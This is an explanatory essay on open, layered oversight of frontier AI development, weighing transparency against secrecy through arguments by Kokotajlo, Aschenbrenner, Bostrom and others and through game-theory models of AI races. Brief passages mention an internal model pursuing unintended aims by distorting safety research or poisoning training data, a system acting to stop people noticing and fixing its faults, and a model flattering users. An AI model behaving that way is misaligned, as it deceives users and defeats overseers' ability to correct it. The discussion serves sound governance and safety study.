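# Open, layered oversight of AI development, and the conflict between transparency and secrecy in a competitive race

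## What open, layered oversight of AI development means

Open, layered oversight of AI development is the idea that several independent bodies should be able to see and check how developers build the most capable AI systems, so that the work is still checked if one body fails. The proposed overseers usually include a developer's own safety staff, its board, outside assessors, the national government, other states and the public. Competition discourages this openness because developers and states fear that what they show an overseer will reach a rival, a thief or an attacker.

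### Frontier AI and how developers build it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, summarising documents or operating a computer. A frontier developer is a company or, less often, a state project that trains the most capable models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

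*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development in stages. Staff first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network (many layers of simple connected computing units) processes this data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who holds them can run it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call this computing power compute and often measure it in arithmetic operations. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers. Finally, the developer adds software such as filters and a chat window, and deploys the system to customers or its own staff.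 Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

### What there is to keep secret

The weights are the most obvious thing to steal, since a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who obtained them could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. When *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) appeared, no company's protection met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. A developer at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders.

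Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, including designs, training methods and recipes for mixing data. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that developers increasingly withhold this knowledge for commercial reasons, and that protecting it from theft is probably more neglected than protecting model weights.

Researchers can partly measure how much these secrets matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how far each model's score on a broad knowledge test depended on training compute, release period (a stand-in for progress that all developers share) and developer. At the frontier, higher compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers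 got the same result with up to 61 times less compute than others. A stolen training method would therefore not be enough to bring a rival short of chips to the frontier, though it could help that rival build a decent model with less compute.

The estimate gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period, so a recent invention does not show up as that developer's secret. The data also end in March 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, where unpublished methods may matter more.

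Capability results are a developer's findings about what a model can do, including dangerous things. Before any product appears, a rival can learn from these results what is achievable.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on models that do privileged work: AI research, generating training data, testing other models, and maintaining the company's infrastructure. If such a model pursued aims its developers did not intend, it could distort safety research or poison its successor's training data. Tests of public products may miss such behavior.

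An incident is a failure of a model, a safeguard or the security around them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Candid incident reports and safety cases help both overseers and attackers because they show where the defences are weak.

### Three meanings of openness

A developer that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download them, as Meta did with Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek did with R1. Outsiders can then run, study and alter the model, but they do not necessarily learn what data it was trained on or what went wrong during its development.

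Open research means publishing the methods, so that other people can repeat and extend the work. Rivals are among the readers.

Transparency here means giving a specified audience specified information about AI development, whether or not that audience is the public. It differs from open research because the weights and methods can stay unpublished. For example, an inspector might read training records in a guarded room. Kwon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dark*, compares public transparency to nutrition labels, which inform the buyer without giving away the recipe. The most far-reaching proposals are for total research transparency, which is largely indistinguishable from open research.

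Bommasani and colleagues write that "openness and transparency are not the same," but they found that developers of open-weight models disclosed more on average, especially about how they built the models.

### The layers, from the inside out

Layering is an old engineering principle. Bengio and colleagues call it defence in depth and compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in the next. The protection fails where the holes line up. If the board, the assessor and the government all work from documents that the same managers selected, an omission from those documents gets past all three.

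**The internal team** sees the most, and sees it first. It can stop an experiment the same day, but its members work for the company they are checking. OpenAI (2025) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

**The board** can overrule a company's leadership. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. But directors usually work part-time and rely heavily on managers for information.

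**An external assessor** is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models, practices or claims. Unlike an internal team, it can compare companies, and outsiders have more reason to believe its published judgements. In February and March 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An embedded assessor's staff work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Both kinds of assessor normally get access by invitation. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers these inner layers with internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in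 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

**The national government** can compel answers, punish false ones, and compare what it learns with secret intelligence about foreign threats. It can also work by agreement. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A government does not have to share what it learns. In August 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to keep its own rules for vetting models from the public.

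**Other states** want to know whether a foreign country is keeping its side of an agreement, which no domestic layer can settle. Verification means checking this without relying on the other party's word. Inspectors would look at large data centres, how much compute they hold, and whether model weights stay in a few known places. The size at which a data centre matters is unsettled. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) offers 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 top-end chips as possible thresholds. Managed access is inspection under rules that let the inspected party shield what inspectors do not need to see. Inspectors would most want to rule out a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the parties to an agreement.

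**The public** sees the least of any layer, but it is the largest and most varied. Journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to notice harm, and they can respond as voters and customers. OpenAI's tests missed a fault that made an update to GPT-4o flatter users, and Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that outside experts might have caught it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication is enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

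### Who could see what

There is no general agreement on which audience should get which information. The proposals of Brundage and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues, and Bommasani and colleagues, together with the verification literature, suggest roughly the division shown in this table. The column for other states is the most speculative.

| Information | Internal team and board | External assessor | National government | Other states | Public |
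|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Access for selected staff | Secure access to the model's internals | Evidence of protection against theft | Proof that they stay in known places | Nothing, unless the developer releases them |
| Algorithmic secrets | Everything | Selected details, on site, under a confidentiality agreement | Selected details, if it can guard them | Nothing | Nothing |
| Capability results | Everything | Results, and the means to repeat the tests | Results before release | Undecided | Some test scores and any large leap |
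| Internal deployments | Everything | Exact uses and degree of autonomy | Regular risk summaries | Compute in monitored data centres | Broad list of uses |
| Incidents and safety cases | Full account | Full evidence | Full account in some cases | Undecided | Summary or redacted version |

Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of one row. While Mythos was still unreleased, Anthropic told the public that staff had used it widely in the later stages of its own development, and that they reported being about four times as productive with an early version. A rival could copy little from that. Under the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, an external assessor would also learn which parts of the training process such a model worked on and how long it ran without human direction, information that would be valuable to a competitor.

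California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a developer to provide quarterly summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify what it must say about the deployment itself. The developer's board can ask for everything, while a foreign government currently sees only what is public. Even with monitors in the data centre, that government might learn only that the chips were in use.

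### From open papers to closed reports

AI companies used to publish much more. According to The Fletcher School, OpenAI originally aimed to make its findings public and royalty-free. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that most leading models still use, including those of Google's competitors. But in its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

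The clearest break came in March 2023, when OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) without details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision. In the same passage, OpenAI promised to share further technical details with additional third parties, so it was already distinguishing between the public and a chosen audience.

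Google DeepMind followed in 2025 with stricter vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), which cites a Financial Times report that drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The company now holds back strategic papers for six months, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, and one researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

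Conference records loosely fit the story. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and reports that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell. But the share would also fall if universities wrote more papers, and the industry papers that still appear document their methods better than before.

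### The race, and the question it raises

An AI race is a contest in which coming first seems so valuable that each competitor feels pressure to be less cautious. Companies compete for customers, investment and staff. OpenAI stated in April 2025 that it might adjust its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this was a race to the bottom. There is also a race between states for military and economic advantage. Axios describes the White House's earlier approach as rapid innovation without guardrails in a bid to beat China. The two races are connected, because a state that steals a company's model weights could erase years of another country's lead.

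Disclosure can speed up a race even when no technique leaks. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that reveals it has shifted a large amount of compute to internal use. Its competitors may then feel compelled to make the same shift. Secrecy is also risky, because a government that cannot see what its rivals are doing may assume the worst.

Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets or weaknesses, a difficulty called the transparency-security trade-off. The question is whether overseers can learn enough to judge the work, and to know that others are keeping their promises, without revealing too much to rivals. The answer may well depend on the kind of information. A government can check that a developer guards its weights properly without receiving a copy, but an assessor judging a training method must see at least part of it.

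## The arguments for disclosure and for secrecy

An assessor with access to a developer's internal work may catch a dangerous mistake but may also leak a valuable secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the first possibility matters more, and argues broadly for disclosure in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He sees a good chance that a company will build it before 2030, and expects the company's leaders to hide it while they use it to build still more powerful systems. He guessed that, at the time, the public usually heard about a new capability three to nine months after it was developed.

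### Too few people to catch mistakes

Kokotajlo argues that strict secrecy leaves only a few dozen people to work out whether the newest AI is trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials to decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He also argues that hurried development will produce faults, including a few that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, one such fault could be catastrophic. He concludes that developers should let far more experts work on the problem, and he estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to it.

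In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that outsiders who cannot see a system can make it neither safer nor more powerful. Openness therefore favours safety only if safety work gains more from outside help than capability work does. Bostrom offers two reasons why it might. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety lasts longer. Safety also benefits everyone, which gives outsiders more reason to work on it than a company has. This second reason becomes a reason against openness when the developer is unusually conscientious, because outsiders would dilute its focus on safety.

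The practical objection to disclosure is that giving experts the access they need also leaks information to rivals. Kokotajlo wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He also wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and let employees criticise safety cases in public without vetting. A commenter on the essay replied that these measures would point rivals to the right research directions, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the outputs. Later comments suggested a small usage allowance for each researcher and human audits of about 0.1% of the transcripts. Those limits would make misuse and copying harder, but rivals could still learn about promising research from the published scores and from what employees say in public.

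### Regulators who depend on the companies they regulate

Bommasani and colleagues base their argument about regulators on the history of other industries. A company knows more than anyone else about the dangers of its product and has a financial reason to play them down. A regulator with no other source of information will act late or not at all. They conclude that the law should make companies disclose what they know, and that independent experts should check it.

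The main example in the case for disclosure is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the manufacturers' own research confirmed it. The manufacturers still funded public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they lobbied successfully for a mild one-line warning on cigarette packets in 1966. The oil company ExxonMobil similarly called global warming projections speculative in public, while its own researchers modelled warming with 63–83% accuracy.

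Several commenters on a draft of the California report thought the comparison was unfair because AI companies voluntarily publish safety reports and frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument supports telling the regulator, but not necessarily the public, since an official could read a company's risk assessments in confidence. But confidential reporting could create the situation Kokotajlo fears, in which a company and a few officials keep a secret from everyone else.

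### Secret control and concentrated power

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy makes abuse of power more likely, even if the AI does not go wrong. Whoever controls the first AGI may gain unprecedented power over everyone else, and secrecy would limit that control to a company's leadership and part of the executive branch. People outside that group cannot oppose plans they don't know about.

Kokotajlo expects even ill-intentioned company leaders to tell the US president, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would treat the whistleblower as a traitor. The group could then use its AI to take over the government. It might also give in to smaller temptations, such as asking the AI how to avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions. He and the policy analyst Dean Ball had earlier called such an imbalance "fundamentally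 inconsistent with our republican form of government" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

Another commenter answered that publicity would not change who holds power, because power belongs to whoever sets the goals of a superhuman AI, and the same people would still set them after an announcement. If the developers invited the whole population to choose the goals, the government would probably take over the process. Even if it did not, no existing voting system turns the wishes of millions of people into goals that faithfully reflect them.

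Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions under his proposals. He claims only that the worst abuses become less likely when the rest of society knows what is happening. This limited claim is easier to defend, since courts, legislators and employees can only resist what they know about.

The effect also depends on what a company reveals. Bostrom observes that publishing code and methods spreads the ability to build AI, which makes a monopoly less likely. Publishing what AI systems can do lets a government see when to nationalise the leading project. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose these capabilities, which could shift power from a company to a state without spreading it more widely.

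### Risks the public does not know about

One argument for disclosure is that people cannot accept or refuse a risk without knowing that it exists. Developers impose risks on people who have no part in the work, so on this view secret development wrongs those people even if it ends well. Kokotajlo and Ball note that every frontier company says democratic deliberation should set AI policy. They argue that such deliberation is impossible when the public, and even many experts, have no idea what the companies are building.

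Bommasani and colleagues add that people can reduce many risks individually, for example by wearing a seat belt, but cannot opt out of the effects of AI on a whole society. This strengthens people's claim to information. Information is not enough, however, because people who are told about a risk they cannot refuse have not consented to it. They would also need some influence over the decision.

Bostrom mentions that some technocrats worry a wide public debate would produce more controversy than understanding, as they believe happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. That may be a reason to expect worse decisions from such a debate, but it doesn't rebut the view that the people at risk have a right to decide.

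### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind about announcements

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness. He thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader says. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of milestones through spying, even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

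He also decided that he had treated openness too simply, as a single scale from published weights to total secrecy. His current compromise is that the public should know what the latest systems can do, and scientists should be able to study them and criticise the safety case, but the weights should be kept from terrorists.

The new position assumes that rivals are already going at full speed and that they already know what is going on. One commenter doubted the second assumption for American companies, which probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Another replied that people in the industry and investors know roughly what is going on anyway. The public, by contrast, lacks a credible source and so can dismiss the news as hype. The same commenter thought the real question was whether a company with a bigger lead would spend more on safety.

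Others suggested that shared knowledge might speed up the whole field, or that it might discourage investment by making discoveries less valuable, but none of them had data. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the game-theory paper *Racing to Ruin* concluded that firms can coordinate a slowdown if they have some transparency and can see each other as trustworthy and rational.

### The four measures of 2024

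Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They agreed on four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require. SB 53, a later California law, made parts of these measures mandatory.

- A company tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, without saying how it achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement and withhold the company's name. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires on internal use go to the state, not to the public. Anthropic's statements about Mythos before its release came closer to the proposal, and they were voluntary.
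- A company publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing this in 2024. SB 53 does not require it.
- A company publishes its safety cases, redacted where necessary, including those for models it has not released. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a general safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. That is less than a public safety case for an unreleased model.
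- The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks. SB 53 does so for staff whose work involves managing serious risks.

Part of the industry supported legal duties of this kind. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. It argued that companies were disclosing this information voluntarily and could otherwise stop as their models became more powerful.

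### Dangerous findings

The simplest argument for secrecy is that some AI models and findings could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, and nobody can take them back after publication. A developer should therefore withhold them until it can show that the risk is manageable. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) apply this argument to open weights. Some people strip out a model's safeguards deliberately, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

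Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not occurred by July 2025, but they warn against treating this as proof of safety. They note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A single cautious developer may therefore achieve little by withholding its own model.

The misuse argument is much stronger for weights and detailed instructions than for facts about risk. For example, a public statement that a model can find software flaws is of little use to an attacker who doesn't have the model and doesn't know what the flaws are. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can describe general dangers openly, especially those that other models have already shown. They favor handling a specific weakness as computer security specialists do, by warning those who can fix it before telling everyone else.

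### Theft, and what a lead is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argues for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He warns that a spy would not need to copy the weights, because an employee could pass on a key training method in a short conversation. He describes security at the leading companies as no better than that of an ordinary start-up, and expects China to make AI its top intelligence target. A thief who took a model able to do AI research could start automating research at once, and the American lead would vanish. He argues that if the lead shrank from one or two years to one or two months, the United States would lose the time it needs to make AI safe. He therefore calls for the country to lock down its AI companies with the government's help.

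He envisions severe measures. Data centres, including those that only run finished models, would have no connection to outside networks. Researchers would work in guarded rooms, undergo intense vetting and know only what their own tasks required. A security expert told him that even an all-out private effort to protect the weights would probably fail if stealing them became China's top priority.

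Aschenbrenner estimated that the secret methods were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, or even more. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained most of the performance gap at the frontier, which suggests that he overestimated them. But he was predicting that companies' methods would diverge once they stopped publishing, and the study's data end less than a year after he wrote.

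Bostrom explains more carefully why a lead might matter. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and more of them are close to the front. Suppose making a new system controllable takes six months of extra work after the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be ahead. One that is only weeks ahead would lose its lead by doing the work, and if there are enough competitors, someone will go ahead without it. The same applies if safety measures make a system slower.

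This doesn't show that a leader able to pause would do so. Kokotajlo expects a secret leader to use its advantage to build faster, in which case secrecy removes the critics without making development any safer. The disagreement is mostly about how company executives and presidents behave under pressure.

In reply to the complaint that security slows research, Aschenbrenner argues that working at 90% of normal speed and keeping an advantage is better than working at full speed and losing everything to theft. A researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thinks this underestimates the harm to safety work. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, much current safety work consists of experimenting with the most capable model to see how it responds, which requires the wide access that strict security forbids. Researchers would wait for approvals, have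 trouble exporting data about a model's internal workings, and have fewer colleagues to consult. The researcher still considers these drawbacks small compared with the benefit of keeping dangerous models secure. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, around 40 people from across the industry are working to make RAND's highest security level possible for US companies within three years.

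*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) objects to describing AI as a contest for national survival, because this encourages governments to treat it as one and makes a dangerous race more likely. Governments may compete regardless of what essayists write, but a rival can also see and respond to the secrecy measures themselves.

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner could agree to guard weights and training methods while disclosing capabilities and safety arguments. Their positions on access are incompatible, because 10,000 outside researchers cannot log in to a model in a data centre with no outside connection.

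### Trade secrets as the reward for investment

Companies also keep secrets to make money, and economists have long defended the practice. Anyone can use an idea once it is public, so its inventor earns little from it. Investors will fund less research if they expect competitors to benefit for free. Requiring openness could therefore slow progress. Bostrom traces this reasoning to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow.

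Bostrom also lists the incentives to do research that would remain under openness. Copying takes time, so an inventor keeps a short advantage. Doing original research helps a company understand everyone else's, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Openness also saves companies the effort of rediscovering each other's results. Overall, he finds it unclear whether a general openness rule would speed up or slow down progress.

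It is also unclear whether slower progress would be a drawback of openness. Bostrom notes that faster development leaves less time to prepare for advanced AI. Some supporters of total research transparency see the weaker incentive as an advantage, because companies that cannot keep discoveries to themselves have less reason to race for them.

Most disclosure proposals are more limited. Kokotajlo and Ball, for example, would have a company reveal that it had reached a capability but not how, so it would keep most of the commercial reward.

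Bostrom's conclusions depend on the type of information. He thinks developers should share safety techniques, and he generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Publishing science and code does little harm while advanced AI is far off but could be dangerous when it is close. A project could therefore start open and close later, so its early openness wouldn't guarantee that it will share the benefits.

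### Could companies disclose more at no cost?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that much of this conflict is avoidable for now. They believe that AI companies have not yet reached the Pareto frontier, where improving one thing means making another worse. Because the industry is young and its norms are immature, they think it could be more transparent at "minimal, if any, cost" to security, trade secrets or innovation. Much of the information already exists in internal documents. Companies could publish what their competitors already know and give sensitive information to the government.

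Supporters of disclosure cite a 2024 index of 14 major AI developers as evidence of secrecy. The average score was 47% for openness about risks, 32% for the sources of training data and 15% for the effects of models after release. These scores show that companies disclosed little, but they don't show that disclosing more would have had no drawbacks.

A better test is whether some companies have already published that kind of information without obvious harm. Safety frameworks pass this test because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had all published one by July 2025 and remained leading competitors. Broad usage statistics also pass, such as Anthropic's figures on the kinds of work people do with its models.

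Whether to disclose training data is a harder question, because data recipes are part of a company's competitive advantage. Naming sources may also invite copyright claims, though avoiding a justified lawsuit is hardly a legitimate reason for secrecy. Disclosing security practices is harder still to justify. Bommasani and colleagues would like to know whether developers can detect disloyal insiders, but a developer that publicly admitted it couldn't would help potential thieves.

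They propose disclosing sensitive material only to the government, provided it can keep the information safe. That condition is demanding, since Aschenbrenner's examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The rule about what competitors already know is also hard to apply, because outsiders have to rely largely on what the company tells them. The claim that disclosure does no harm is convincing for safety frameworks, usage statistics and general descriptions of risk, but nobody has shown that it holds for training data, security weaknesses or new capabilities.

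### Disclosure without enforcement

Some scholars think the focus on disclosure is misplaced. Publishing a fact does not repair harm, and a company that faces no penalty can publish unflattering facts and carry on. Disclosure may then make the public feel protected while nothing changes, which critics call "transparency washing".

The history of tobacco supports them, because independent evidence that smoking was harmful was public for years before any regulation. In an AI example from Özcan and colleagues, Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit the company to publishing anything.

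Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is not enough and would add independent checks. They argue that if outsiders verify what companies publish, the careless ones will stand out and companies will compete to look safer. They call this a "race to the top" but give no example of it happening in AI.

Anthropic proposed the narrower remedy of making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own framework. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, and ignoring a company policy is often legal. If lying about compliance were a crime or a civil offence, an employee could report the lie with legal protection.

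A ban on lying would not stop a company from publishing a truthful but weak safety case and going ahead anyway. Kokotajlo and Ball deliberately did not require regulators to approve safety cases, so that the public and scientists could evaluate them and offer feedback. Such criticism will change a company's plans only if its leaders choose to listen, or if customers, investors or legislators penalize the company for ignoring it.

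## What mathematical models of races say about sharing information

Kokotajlo and his critics disagreed about whether news of one company's progress makes its rivals more reckless. Researchers have studied that question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Their answers conflict, partly because they consider different kinds of news, and rivals have different reasons to react to each. A developer might disclose its capability (how good it is at building AI or how far it has got), its safety effort (how much speed it gives up for precautions), or a danger it has found.

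### Knowing how strong the rivals are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

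Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own choice. The percentages below come from putting numbers into their formulas for two teams.

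| What each of the *n* teams knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Average disaster risk, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Average disaster risk, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(*en*) | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability, *c* | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability, including the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up | Δ/*e* | 42% | 42% |

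The formula for ignorant teams comes from comparing the expected gain and loss when a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *se*/μ = 1/*n*.

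Suppose that *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and that the two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. If they know neither capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses *s* = 0.6 and wins, with a 40% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows it can almost catch up by dropping its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader can then choose a safety level no higher than its lead of 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%.

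Suppose instead that the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4. With private knowledge, the leader still gives up a little safety, and the risk is 10%. With public knowledge, it sees that nobody can catch it and takes no risk at all. Under public knowledge, the risk is therefore high in close races and low in lopsided ones. The averages in the table are taken over all possible pairs of capabilities. For two teams, the private average is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) when μ is no more than 1 + *e*, and the public average is 1 − μ/(3*e*) + (μ − *e*)³/(3*e*μ²) when μ is at least *e*.

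In the last column of the table, the order reverses, and private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge. With low enmity, a leader needs a smaller margin to feel safe. With a low μ, even the best team is weak, and it cuts corners when it doesn't know that its rival is weak too. So even in this model, "more information is more dangerous" holds generally only in comparison with total ignorance.

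No one could now choose total ignorance as a policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought it roughly described AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Today's developers know a good deal about their own position, so the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge. The model also considers disclosure only to other teams, so the outcome would not change if an assessor or a government learned a team's capability and kept it confidential.

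### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the highest score always wins, whereas *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each has a score *k*, again capability minus safety. State 1 wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* = 1 and 88% of the time if *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier model.

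Public knowledge of capability is safer than private knowledge when *m* is low, and more dangerous when *m* and enmity are both high. In one plotted example (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two above *m* = 6. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot, so a state gains little from cutting corners on safety even against a close rival. With public knowledge, a weak state can also see that it is too far behind for cutting corners to be worthwhile. When *m* is high, a tiny lead decides the race, so two states that discover they are level both abandon their precautions.

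Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without offering proof. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. Sputnik was a public demonstration between close rivals, and the United States responded by launching its own satellite four months later.

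There are too few of these cases to test the model, and they were too obviously chosen to fit it. The missile race was also largely about the number of weapons, whereas the model concerns precautions that a state skips while inventing something new.

The practical advice is to disclose capability early in a technology's life and keep it private near the end, which resembles Bostrom's view on when to publish science and code. Following this advice requires judging how decisive the AI race is. In 2023 the three researchers cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, which suggested a low *m*. Progress since then makes this harder to believe, and the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains most of the performance gap at the frontier also suggests that luck plays a smaller part. But being able to predict test scores doesn't mean we can predict who will win the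 race, and nobody has measured *m* for AI.

### When rivals have time to respond

In both models each side chooses once, whereas real developers watch each other and adjust, so news about capability can give them a reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Further progress risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does too. If the rival sees a stop immediately, it also stops. If the rival finds out late, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues, so it can be rational for both to race until disaster strikes.

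However, faster detection does not always help. A firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If it has moderate trust in the rival, faster detection means the firm loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, and an equilibrium in which both stop early can disappear. That equilibrium returns when detection becomes faster still.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can avoid it by "pacing", which means advancing together at speed *g*.

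Each firm can hide a new model for a time *L* before deploying it. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). For example, if models stay hidden for six months (*L* = 6) and firms doing safety research progress at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5), the cheating firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed work. Its rival will start racing after discovering this, but the cheating firm will keep its lead.

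Whether this is tempting enough to ruin the arrangement depends on how dangerous the race is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and λ the effective rate of disaster in a race.

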